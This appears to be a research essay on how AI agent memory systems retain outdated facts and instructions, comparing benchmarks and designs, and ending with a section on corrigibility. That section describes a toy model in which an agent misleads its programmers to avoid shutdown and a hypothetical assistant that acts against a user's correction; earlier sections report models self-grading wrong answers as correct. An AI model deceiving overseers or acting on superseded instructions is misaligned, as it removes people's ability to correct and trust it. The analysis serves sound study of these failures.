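The first two rows show that she was living in Bristol on 27 April. The last two show that the assistant still had Leeds as her address that day, which would explain why it sent a parcel there.

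According to Zep, a language model extracts the validity dates from the conversation. If a message gives no start date, the system uses the date of the message, so the Leeds record starts on 1 March even if she had lived there for years. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives "where did the user live in February?" as a question this design can answer, but here no record covers February. Invalidating a record also doesn't change an answer about the present unless the search or the reader uses the end date.

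Filtering keeps both records and selects which of them the reader should see for each question, so a mistake affects only one answer. Mem0 used to have a language model compare each new fact with the existing memories and decide whether to add, update or delete. In April 2026 it switched to only adding memories. Mem0's *The token efficient memory algorithm* explains that updates sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that would have been useful later.

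### Why the first result is not enough

StaleBench compares these approaches on the same facts from Wikidata, whose dates determine which version of a fact is current. In this test, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions.

The repair that takes the least work is to put the newer of the two statements most similar to the question first. Murshed found that this raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53.3%, because the current version was often not among those two statements.

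Reordering leaves the outdated statements in the results. Results are contaminated when they include both the current version of a fact and an outdated one. Murshed measured contamination in the top five statements, then gave those five to two language models, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and GLM-4.6, to answer from. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last four columns show how often the models answered correctly.

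| Method | Current version first | Contaminated | Qwen2.5 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Similarity search, reordered by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Overwrite facts with the same subject | 97.2 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Search by subject, keep all versions | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
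| Search by subject, keep the latest version | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two methods returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. Without dates, their scores still differed by 65.6 points with Qwen2.5 and 29.5 points with GLM-4.6, because one method left old versions further down the list. A test that checked only the first result would have scored them as equal.

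In a second experiment, accuracy depended on the order of the statements. Qwen2.5 was right 99.1% of the time when it saw only the current statement. With one outdated statement added, it was right 85.0% of the time if the current statement came last and 31.4% if it came first. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 63.7% and 59.2%, respectively. Qwen2.5 mostly repeated whichever statement it read last, so putting the newest one first made its answers worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the five statements, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3% with reordering by date, but none of its answers changed with overwriting.

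Showing the year beside each statement closed the gap for Qwen2.5 and narrowed it to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. For these facts, correct dates worked nearly as well as deletion.

Overwriting relies on statements arriving in order, but an assistant might read an old email about Leeds after the user has told it about Bristol. When the final two versions arrived in the wrong order for a quarter of the facts, overwriting put the current version first for only 72.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. For those facts, the reader saw only an outdated statement, with no sign of a conflict. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date restored the 97.2%, but this relies on correct dates.

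### Failing to see that two statements concern one fact

Overwriting and invalidation both require the system to recognise that a new statement is about a fact it already holds. This was easy in the main test because every statement used the subject's full name. Murshed then shortened the names in later statements, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". The table shows how often the current version came first.

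| How the system matches statements | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Approximate spelling, also used on the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |

Even perfect matching lost about 15 points, because the question used the full name and similarity search sometimes failed to connect it to a statement that used the short one. Matching the name in the question as well as in the stored statements raised the result for approximate spelling from 71.4% to 83.1%, about level with perfect matching. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because every question in the test gave the subject's full name.

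When a system misses a match, both versions stay in the store and contaminate later results. When statements used short forms of names, exact matching scattered 89.3% of the facts over several records. The opposite error is a wrong merge, which treats statements about different facts as versions of the same one. Matching with the list of short forms left only 6.6% of facts scattered, but it produced 25 records that mixed different facts, compared with 2 when the statements used full names. After a wrong merge, overwriting destroys information, while invalidation keeps it recoverable. When matching was good, invalidation was as accurate as overwriting but required about twice as many records (995 against 467).

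Asking a language model to do the matching did not solve the problem. Murshed gave GLM-4.6 the four most similar stored statements and asked which, if any, concerned the same fact. The current version then came first for 84.6% of questions with full names and 45.9% of those with short forms. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model often failed to match it. Murshed tried only one model and one prompt, and did not give the model a list of names. Conversation can also be harder than this test, because a user may say "my new place" without naming anything.

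### Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE

Murshed also ran four memory systems on 150 of the facts. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 answered correctly when given the five memories each system returned, without dates. If a row names a model, that model managed the memories. Qwen2.5 managed them for Mem0 and Graphiti.

| System | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 57.3% | 42.7% |
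| Mem0, older version that updates and deletes | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0, newer version that only adds | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen2.5 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE with Qwen2.5 | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The older version of Mem0 sometimes recorded an update without changing the memory's text, so the outdated statement remained. The newer version turned 329 statements into 857 memories and replaced none of them. Mem0 reports that its new method raised its LongMemEval score from 67.8 to 94.4. That result is compatible with Murshed's because Mem0 retrieved up to 200 memories per question instead of five, and only 78 of the benchmark's 500 questions concern changed facts. The newer version's store still contained the current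 facts, and accuracy rose from 62.7% to 99.3% when Murshed matched the name in the question and kept only the newest memory about each subject. That rule was unusually effective because the newest statement was always correct in this test.

Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. It ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Moving the valid facts to the top raised accuracy by 30 points. Zep's hosted service may do better than the default search because, according to Zep, it includes each fact's date range in the text it prepares for the reader.

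LangMem updates existing memories when new statements resemble them. With GLM-4.6, it combined separate statements into career histories, such as a list of a motorcycle racer's teams from 2000 to 2021. Some of these histories included information that GLM-4.6 had learned in training, not from the statements. Qwen2.5 then had more trouble finding the team the question asked for.

ERASE checks the five stored facts closest to each new statement and uses a language model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Murshed rebuilt it from its published description. With GLM-4.6, this version had the best result of the four systems, but with Qwen2.5 it also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention. For 13.3% of questions, no version of the right fact remained in the results. Contamination would look low in those cases because the results contained neither the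 answer nor the conflict.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, compared similar designs on tasks that required action, such as issuing a refund after the agreed amount had changed. Across three language models and three types of work, average success ranged from 30% to 95% with similarity search, from 70% to 100% with a fact store that overwrites old values, and from 80% to 100% with a summary that a model rewrote after each session. In an earlier run with one model, combining similarity search with the fact store did worse than the fact store alone, because the search brought back outdated values. In that run, similarity search retrieved the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

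These results suggest that overwriting old facts works better than returning undated search results, but they don't show that an agent has to delete its history. When the agents read full transcripts in chronological order, all three models succeeded every time on the changed facts. In the simplest customer-support tasks, reading the full transcripts cost nearly twice as much as using the fact store.

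### One obsolete statement among four

In StaleBench, removing old versions also made room for statements about other facts, which could have affected the answers. The October 2026 experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues avoided this problem by always showing four statements. One obsolete version among them still lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and to 87.8% for Qwen3.

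Qwen2.5's accuracy also fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieval limit rose from 64 to 512 tokens, or from about 4 statements to 34, although the newest version was always included. Accuracy on questions with an obsolete version fell from 25.7% to 12.2%, and on the others from 100% to 88.5%. The obsolete versions were already retrieved at the lowest limit, so the extra statements must have made a difficult choice harder. With a history about five times as long, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

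These models made mistakes even though the statements were numbered in order, whereas in StaleBench showing the year solved most of the problem. The smaller version of Qwen2.5 or the invented facts, which contradicted common knowledge, could explain the difference. Showing dates may therefore be enough when a user's address changes, but not when a well-known fact does.

### Separating the archive from the answer

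*What Should an Agent Forget?* describes RD-Forget, a system that keeps its archive unchanged and builds a separate set of facts for each question. A language model reads the question and the history, then extracts the facts needed for the answer and any earlier versions that those facts replaced.

The model assigns each fact to a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope. The system treats an older fact as replaced only if a current fact occupies the same slot. Suppose Mira worked for Acme and now works for Beryl, which is in Lyon. Both jobs belong in the slot for Mira's employer, so the system hides Acme when someone asks which city she works in. Beryl's location has its own slot, so it remains available however old the record is. If someone asks about Mira's previous job, the system makes Acme available again.

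The next table shows the effect of removing parts of the system, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model. The first column of results covers LoCoMo questions about a long conversation, the second covers LongMemEval questions about changed facts, and the third covers MemoryAgentBench questions that combine several facts, some of which have changed.

| Version | Conversation | Changed facts | Combined facts |
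|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Replaced facts stay active | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| Facts extracted without seeing the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| No shared slots | 86.0% | 89.7% | 64.0% |
| No retrieval of replaced facts | 88.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| No instruction to keep every linked fact | 87.2% | 89.7% | 71.0% |

Hiding replaced facts made the largest difference in all three tests. The smallest differences may be noise, since another run of the full system scored 77.0% on combined facts instead of 74.0%. RD-Forget also beat the ACE and ReasoningBank systems with all four language models in the study. This is weaker evidence for its design than the results in the table, because those systems mainly collect strategies for tasks and are not built to track changing facts.

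The main drawback of RD-Forget is the computation needed to read the history for each question. Its 2,048-token limit applies only to the selected facts. Extracting the facts once, before any question arrives, would avoid the repeated reading, but the second row of the ablations suggests that this would lower accuracy by 12 to 18 points, because the model would have to select facts before seeing the question.

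### Penalising outdated information in answers

A benchmark that checks only whether an answer contains the right fact gives full marks to "You live in Leeds or Bristol". Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a measure called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA, that also penalises outdated information:

FAMA = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*))

*P* is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and *A* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight *λ* is the share of outdated facts among all required and outdated facts. With one of each, *λ* is 0.5. "Bristol" scores 1, "Leeds or Bristol" scores 0.5 and "Leeds" scores 0. The penalty is small when outdated facts are a small part of the total. If an answer should include nine facts and leave out one, mentioning the outdated fact lowers the score by at most 0.1, even if that fact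 sends the user to the wrong city.

Uddin and colleagues applied FAMA to Memora, their benchmark of simulated conversations that last a week, a month or three months. The three-month version has about 2,000 sessions for each of ten users, and 37% of the changes to memory are updates or deletions. They tested six memory systems and four language models that read as much of the history as would fit. Each score below is the sum of results on three tasks, with a maximum of 300.

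The memory systems' average penalty for outdated information rose from about 18 points after a week to 29.5 after three months. They accumulated more old facts but did not get better at leaving them out. The penalty for the language models without extra reasoning fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because much of the history no longer fitted into their input, so they lost current facts along with outdated ones.

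The measure also changed the systems' ranking. In the one-month test, MemoryOS scored 112.8, A-Mem 112.0 and Nemori 105.4 when only the required facts counted. With the penalty, Nemori led with 90, ahead of MemoryOS with 84 and A-Mem with about 82.

Outdated information was not the main problem in every task. The researchers examined 25 errors per task, all from the memory system that did best on that task. In recommendation, 16 of the errors came from failing to forget, as when an agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. But 18 of the errors in fact recall, and all 25 in reasoning, came from retrieving only some of the information needed. Removing more records would not fix those errors and could add to them.

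### What deletion can destroy

The clearest reason to keep replaced facts is to answer questions about the past. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared several memory designs and found that designs which discarded the original events after summarising them could no longer answer such questions. Adding a dated record for each event made the answers nearly perfect.

The same tests suggest that history is easier to use when the current record includes it, as in "The user lives in Bristol; she lived in Leeds until April." This format gave correct answers to 79 of 81 questions about the earlier values of changed facts. Storing each version separately with its dates gave 72, because it showed the reader the outdated values again.

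People also need the history to find out why an agent made a mistake. If the assistant has overwritten the Leeds address, nobody can tell whether the parcel went there because of an outdated record or for some other reason. Murshed considers overwriting wrong for compliance records and for disputed claims about a person, because the history is what needs to be kept.

Wrong merges can destroy facts that have not changed. In *Ground Truth First*, one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and a record of a passing cold then replaced it. Every step after the misfiling worked as designed. About a quarter of the facts in that test ended up in the wrong category.

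*MEMOIR* describes a system that tries to prevent this by asking a language model three differently worded questions before it retires a memory. At least two answers must support the replacement. The system keeps the retired memory and can restore it if both statements later turn out to be true under different conditions. If the evidence does not settle a conflict, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping both records with their sources instead of forcing an update.

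### When keeping everything is wrong

A user may want the assistant to forget something that is still true. For example, a woman hiding from a former partner might ask it to forget her old address. If the assistant only gave the record an end date, it would still reveal the address when someone asked where she used to live. *LEDGER* (2026) therefore requires that a deleted fact never come back, even in answers about the past, unless the user states it again. Of the systems compared in the paper, only LEDGER's own linked deletion requests to the stored facts they concerned.

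Erasing the original record may leave copies in summaries, user profiles or embeddings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing or rebuilding everything derived from a deleted record, and checking separately that the deletion worked, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer. It adds that some systems cannot lawfully or safely keep complete histories, and that others should not because the likely harm outweighs the histories' value for diagnosing errors. It may be better not to record some information at all.

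### Errors in the component that decides

Each of these methods needs a way to decide which facts are outdated, usually a language model or a set of rules. Vinayaka tested how errors in that decision affect answers, using 204 questions with about ten memories each. With correct labels, removing outdated memories raised accuracy by 18.6 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 23.0 points for a Claude Sonnet model, compared with showing every memory without labels. When Vinayaka replaced about half of the labels with random wrong ones, removal lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three models. Removal began to help once 67% to 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model.

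Wrongly removing a current memory did more harm than wrongly keeping an outdated one. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and an error rate of 40%, filtering still improved accuracy by 10.7 points when the filter's only mistakes were keeping outdated memories. When its only mistakes were removing current ones, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, though that drop was within the margin of error.

Keeping every memory and labelling the outdated ones avoids this loss, but wrong labels can mislead the model that reads them. For GPT-4o-mini, labels raised accuracy by 15.7 points when they were all correct and lowered it by 11.8 points at the highest error rate. Showing all the memories without labels was safer at that error rate.

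The share of correct labels does not reliably predict the result either. A simple set of rules labelled 81.2% of memories correctly but did not improve GPT-4o-mini's answers, whereas labels with random errors at about the same rate still produced a gain of 7.4 points. The rules treated a repeated statement as a duplicate of the first. If a user moved from Leeds to Bristol and back, the rules would ignore her second statement about Leeds and still give Bristol as her home.

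Vinayaka's remedy is to test the filter on examples from the same setting with known answers, and to use it only if it helps. Across six error rates, this gave 65.5% correct answers, compared with 64.1% for always removing memories and 56.9% for never removing them. The gain over always removing them is small, and most assistants have few such examples to test on.

StaleBench's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a system must remove the right statement for removal to improve accuracy. Suppose the store holds one current and one outdated statement, and the system keeps the current one with probability *c*. GLM-4.6 was right about 99% of the time when it saw only the current statement and never when it saw only the outdated one, so its accuracy after removal would be about 0.99*c*. It scored 59 to 64% when it saw both without dates, so removing one would help if *c* were above about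 0.65. With dates, it scored 94 to 97% when it saw both, so *c* would have to be at least 0.95 to 0.98.

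## How repeated use entrenches a memory

Each time an agent retrieves an outdated record, the record can become more likely to be retrieved again, even if nobody has repeated the information or given new evidence for it. This is called entrenchment. Under MemoryBank and ACT-R, for example, the assistant's five recalls strengthened the Leeds record.

Repetition can also justify confidence. Suppose the odds that a user lives in Leeds start at 1. The assistant then finds three pieces of evidence that are each five times as likely if she lives there than if she doesn't: her own statement, a gas bill and a message from her landlord. If they are independent, the odds rise to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, or a probability of 99%. If the assistant instead has her statement and two summaries it wrote from that statement, the odds rise only to 5, or 83%, because the summaries would be the same whether or not her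 statement was true. A system that counts records would treat both cases as three pieces of evidence.

### Access that leads to more access

One way for a memory to become entrenched is through a scoring rule that rewards use:

1. The user asks for something near her home, and the Leeds record ranks first.
2. The system retrieves the record and raises its score.
3. At the next such question, the higher score helps the Leeds record to rank first again.
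4. The Bristol record stays unused, so its score falls with age.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* and MemoryBank both have rules of this kind. Even the credit that *MEMOIR* gives records for contributing to answers can outweigh relevance, because full credit doubles a record's similarity score. Without the formula's smaller terms, an old record with a similarity of 0.5 and full credit scores 1.0, ahead of an unused record with a similarity of 0.9.

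Credit in this system never falls, so an outdated record keeps its credit unless another part of the system retires the record. The researchers tried letting credit decay, but the system then missed more of the evidence for questions that combine several facts.

### One statement becomes many records

A memory can also become entrenched when the agent saves summaries of what it has retrieved. Suppose the assistant uses the Leeds record to find a dentist and then saves "Found the user a dentist near her home in Leeds." The next week it retrieves both records to answer a question about gyms, and saves another summary that mentions Leeds. After a few more requests, a search for her address returns five records about Leeds, all derived from one statement. If the reader receives only five records, they won't include the Bristol lease.

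This needs no special scoring rule. The summaries resemble the original, so an ordinary similarity search finds them too. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern, in which an agent's decisions determine what it stores and its stored memories shape its later decisions. One bad entry can therefore affect the store for many steps.

### The Memory Echo experiment

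Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested reading and writing back separately in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. They took 190 questions from four existing benchmarks and paired each correct answer with an "old" answer borrowed from another question. For example, the correct answer to where Caroline had moved from four years ago was Sweden, and the old answer was "abstract art".

The researchers tested four memory systems, using three matched histories for each question. In the first, the system stored the old answer once. In the second, it also retrieved that answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it retrieved the answer six times and saved a new record derived from it each time. The researchers then added the same verified correction to every history, ran 30 more searches that left the store unchanged, and asked a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a final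 answer.

They measured how much of the search results came from the old answer, giving more weight to higher positions:

echo density = Σ *w*ᵣ*b*ᵣ*s*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ, with *w*ᵣ = 1/log₂(*r* + 1)

Here *r* is a record's position in the results, *b*ᵣ is 1 if the record comes from the old answer and 0 otherwise, and *s*ᵣ is its similarity to the old answer. In a list of four, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. One old record in first place with a similarity of 1 gives a density of 1/2.56, or 0.39.

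The table gives the density before the correction and the share of correct final answers after it. Storing the old answer once gave the same results as reading it repeatedly, so the two share a column.

| Memory system | Density, stored once or only read | Density, written back | Correct, stored once or only read | Correct, written back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 68.4% |
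| Mem0 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| CoM | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 64.2% |
| LangMem | 0.390 | 0.932 | 98.4% | 67.4% |

After write-back, 20 to 23% of the final answers repeated the old answer, even though the store held a verified correction. None did so in the other two histories.

The copies also persisted. Between the first and last of the 30 later searches, the density went from 0.66 to 0.65 in three of the systems and from 0.68 to 0.67 in CoM. Nothing in the store changed during those searches, so there was little reason for the density to fall. The result shows that copies do not disappear by themselves, but it does not show that they grow stronger over time.

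The six readings had no effect because ranking in these tests evidently did not favor memories that had been used. Access alone therefore entrenches a memory only in systems that rank memories higher for being accessed, while write-back can entrench a memory in any system that stores the copies and searches by similarity.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily this happens in ordinary use. The saved copies repeated the question word for word, and the other records were background text that contained no answer, so the copies were almost certain to rank high. Three of the four systems also gave the same densities to three decimal places after write-back, which suggests that their designs made little difference and that the four results are not independent confirmations. On the other hand, a model should find it easier to reject "abstract art" as a place than a plausible old address.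 Li and colleagues do not estimate how often such copies arise in real conversations.

Writing back can also be useful. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports a small test in which storing past queries with the evidence they had retrieved improved later searches. If the agent had to search hard for a piece of evidence, the saved record makes that evidence easier to find next time, which helps if the evidence is still true.

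### Counting sources instead of records

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose labeling every record with its original source and having summaries inherit the label. The system keeps all records in the store, but when a question arrives, it passes at most one record from each source to the reader and leaves out any that a verified correction has replaced. It also tells the reader to prefer verified facts and checks the answer against them.

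With this remedy, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another model, Kimi K2.6. The starting figures are higher than those for write-back in the previous table because they also include the read-only history. Limiting each source to one record did not produce the gain, as the results for DeepSeek show:

| Version | Correct answers | Old answer repeated |
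|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One record per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Replaced records left out | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, with verified facts preferred | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Full remedy, with a check of the answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Limiting each source to one record lowered accuracy by 17 points when this was the only change. Li and colleagues suggest that the limit can remove useful context. Most of the improvement came from giving the reader the verified fact. The gain also varied between memory systems. With DeepSeek, accuracy reached 100% on A-MEM and Mem0 but rose by only about 2 points on CoM and LangMem.

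In a test with missing or unreliable corrections, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning, from 78.5% to 69.0%, where the model had not been repeating old answers.

For the user who moved, counting sources would reduce the five records about Leeds to one. The reader could then see the Bristol lease, but would still have to work out which city was current. This method would also require the source of each record, which the benchmark supplied but an agent's own summaries often lose.

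### Mistakes that return through experience

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar loop, called error reproduction, that runs through an agent's actions. Suppose a shopping agent succeeds once by choosing the cheapest item and stores the rule "Always choose the cheapest item." It follows the rule on its next ten tasks, then writes new rules based on its records of those tasks. The records show it choosing the cheapest item each time, so the new rules may contain the same mistake, even if the original rule is deleted first.

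The researchers compared agents that stored such guidance with agents that wrote it for one task and then discarded it. Both kinds of agent kept records of what they had done. The table shows how often each succeeded on new tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Model | Tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
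| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

This is good evidence against storing the guidance in these settings, but it does not show that reproduced errors caused the difference. To look for such errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records of tasks that had used a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 points. Difficult tasks could also explain this, since they would lower the success rates for both the old rule and the new one.

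Stored guidance can also help. On 30 tasks in another benchmark, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. In a WebShop test, having a stronger model review each rule before storage raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the reviewed rules to the agent that normally discarded its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

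Errors can also return when an agent keeps a single running summary and rewrites it after every step. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tracked two claims through one such summary, written by a small language model. According to the summary, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next summary corrected the room but still listed the unknown substance in the pot.

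Over the following updates, the summary again gave the wrong room, although the agent had not moved. The claim about the pot stayed in the summary despite repeated observations that the pot was empty, then became vague and disappeared without being corrected. Choi and colleagues chose this episode after seeing the results, so it shows that a corrected claim can return but not how often this happens.

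### Comparison with human memory

People also keep relying on information after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment in which people read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. They then read that there was no evidence against the company, but still tended to agree that it was responsible.

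The effect can occur even when people remember the correction and have been warned about it, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that corrections usually reduce people's reliance on the false information, though often not to the level of people who never read it. The evidence is less consistent for impressions of other people. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a retracted claim about someone may have a lasting influence only if it fits the other things people have read about that person.

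Repetition also affects belief. In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had heard them in earlier sessions. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. As with write-back, a claim becomes more influential without new evidence for it.

Psychologists disagree about why corrected information keeps its influence. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes one explanation, in which people retrieve the original claim but not the correction. Something similar happens when five records about Leeds fill the search results, so Bristol does not appear. The rival explanation is that people build a mental model of the event, and a correction that removes the cause leaves a gap in it. The Memory Echo results also loosely parallel this explanation.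 Leaving out replaced records nearly eliminated the old answers, but accuracy did not rise until the system also prioritized the verified fact.

The analogy fails in other ways. In the Memory Echo tests, an old answer that the system had stored once had no measurable influence after the correction, whereas people can show the continued influence effect after reading a claim once. Reading a record six times left the store unchanged, while recalling something strengthens a person's memory of it. An engineer can search an agent's store for every copy of a claim and remove it, which a person cannot do with her own memory. The human findings are therefore a reason to look for similar failures in agents, but they are poor evidence about what causes those failures or how to fix them.

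### Crediting only successful use

*When to Forget* instead proposes raising a record's score after a success and lowering it after a failure. In its simulation, the outdated memory's score fell from about 0.97 before the facts changed to 0.40 about 200 tasks afterwards, even though the score made up 40% of the ranking and so favoured the old memory at first. With reliable feedback, using a memory can therefore undo its entrenchment, because each failure makes it less likely to be retrieved again.

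It is hard to tell which memories are useful when they always come up together. In one simulation, a very useful memory and an almost useless one both ended with a score of 0.49. Their scores began to separate clearly only when the useful one came up alone in 30% of the tasks. Useful memories also got low scores if the agent needed them only for difficult tasks.

An agent that judges its own success can entrench its mistakes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

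Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 memories are wrong, and that the system is seven times as likely to retrieve a memory with a good grade as one with a bad grade. If the grades are accurate, the wrong memories account for 1.6% of retrievals. If half of the wrong memories get a good grade by mistake, that share rises to 6%.

A stronger judge may make the same mistakes as a weaker one. Asadolahi and colleagues measured how closely the stored grades of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the truth. The correlation was 0.22 at first and 0.32 after GPT-5.4 helped correct the grades, but 0.81 with a checker that looked up outside evidence. As with repeated statements, a second opinion adds much more if its errors are independent of the first's.

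Memory can help an agent even when its memories are graded imperfectly. On a test of writing database queries, an agent that graded its own memories succeeded 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% without memory. Correcting inflated grades, without access to the right answers, raised the success rate to 56.9%.

### Trying rarely used records

A system can also make a point of retrieving records that it has seldom used. *MEMOIR* adds this bonus to each record's score:

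bonus = 0.05 √(ln(1 + *t*)/(1 + *n*))

Here *t* is the number of questions so far and *n* is the number of times the system has retrieved the record. After 100 questions, the bonus is 0.11 for an unused record and 0.02 for one with 20 retrievals. In the earlier example, this narrows the old record's lead from 0.10 to about 0.02. The bonus can therefore change which record ranks higher when their scores are close, but it cannot always overcome credit from past use.

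The researchers tested this on 1,905 questions about long conversations, measuring the share of needed evidence that appeared in the top five results. Credit for past use alone raised the share by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Credit and the bonus together raised it by 1.13 points, or by 1.50 when the system gave credit only when the model was confident in its answer. This fits the idea that the bonus helps, but the researchers did not test the difference between credit alone and credit with the bonus.

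Rarely used records are not necessarily more accurate. The bonus might bring up the Bristol lease while the assistant still relies on Leeds. But after the assistant has used the Bristol address for a few months, Leeds would be the rarely used record, and the same bonus would start to bring it back.

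## Corrigibility: when memory outlasts a correction

An agent stores instructions as well as facts, and people change their instructions. Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that it may pay household bills of up to £500 without asking. In May it pays a fraudulent invoice, and she tells it to ask her before every payment. In July a plumber's bill for £300 arrives. The assistant searches its memory for how to handle bills, finds the March permission ranked above the May correction, and pays without asking her.

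Corrigibility is the disposition of a system to accept correction, changed instructions and shutdown from those responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage
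- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

Nayebi (2026) explains that corrigibility is appealing because developers do not have to specify all of human value in advance if they can still correct the system when it goes wrong.

### Resisting a correction and losing one

Soares and colleagues were concerned with agents whose goals give them a reason to resist correction. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its job and 2 points for shutting down when someone presses a button, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If misleading its programmers would reduce its score for finishing the job to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. An agent that maximises its expected score would therefore mislead them.

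Making shutdown worth 20 points creates the opposite problem, because the agent gains by getting someone to press the button. In this simple model, both incentives disappear if shutdown is worth 10 points, the same as finishing the job. But Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. They also thought it unwise to rely on penalties for deception, since the agent would still have a reason to look for ways around them.

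The assistant that paid the plumber had accepted the correction in May and had no such incentive to ignore it in July. If the model had seen the May record, it would probably have asked. Repeating the correction in the current conversation could therefore help tell the two failures apart. An agent that had only lost the correction should then comply, while one with a goal-based reason to resist would still have that reason.

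### The argument that stale memory threatens corrigibility

The argument has four premises:

1. A correction has to govern what the agent does in later sessions, not only its next reply.
2. If the model's weights stay fixed, a correction reaches later sessions only as a stored record.
3. Memory systems sometimes lose that record, or rank the instruction it replaced above it.
4. Agents tend to act on the records they retrieve.

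It follows that an agent can accept a correction without any resistance and still act against it later.

The first premise is close to the fourth requirement above, since people have not kept their ability to correct an agent if their corrections lapse. The second is too strong, because a developer can retrain the model, a company can change the fixed instructions that every session loads, and a bank can cap the payments an assistant makes. Turning the agent off does not depend on its memory either. The argument therefore applies mainly to corrections given in conversation, which are often the only kind an ordinary user can give. The last two premises are claims about existing systems that experiments can test.

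### Whether this is only unreliability

A sceptic could argue that this is ordinary unreliability, no more a threat to human control than the assistant forgetting a birthday.

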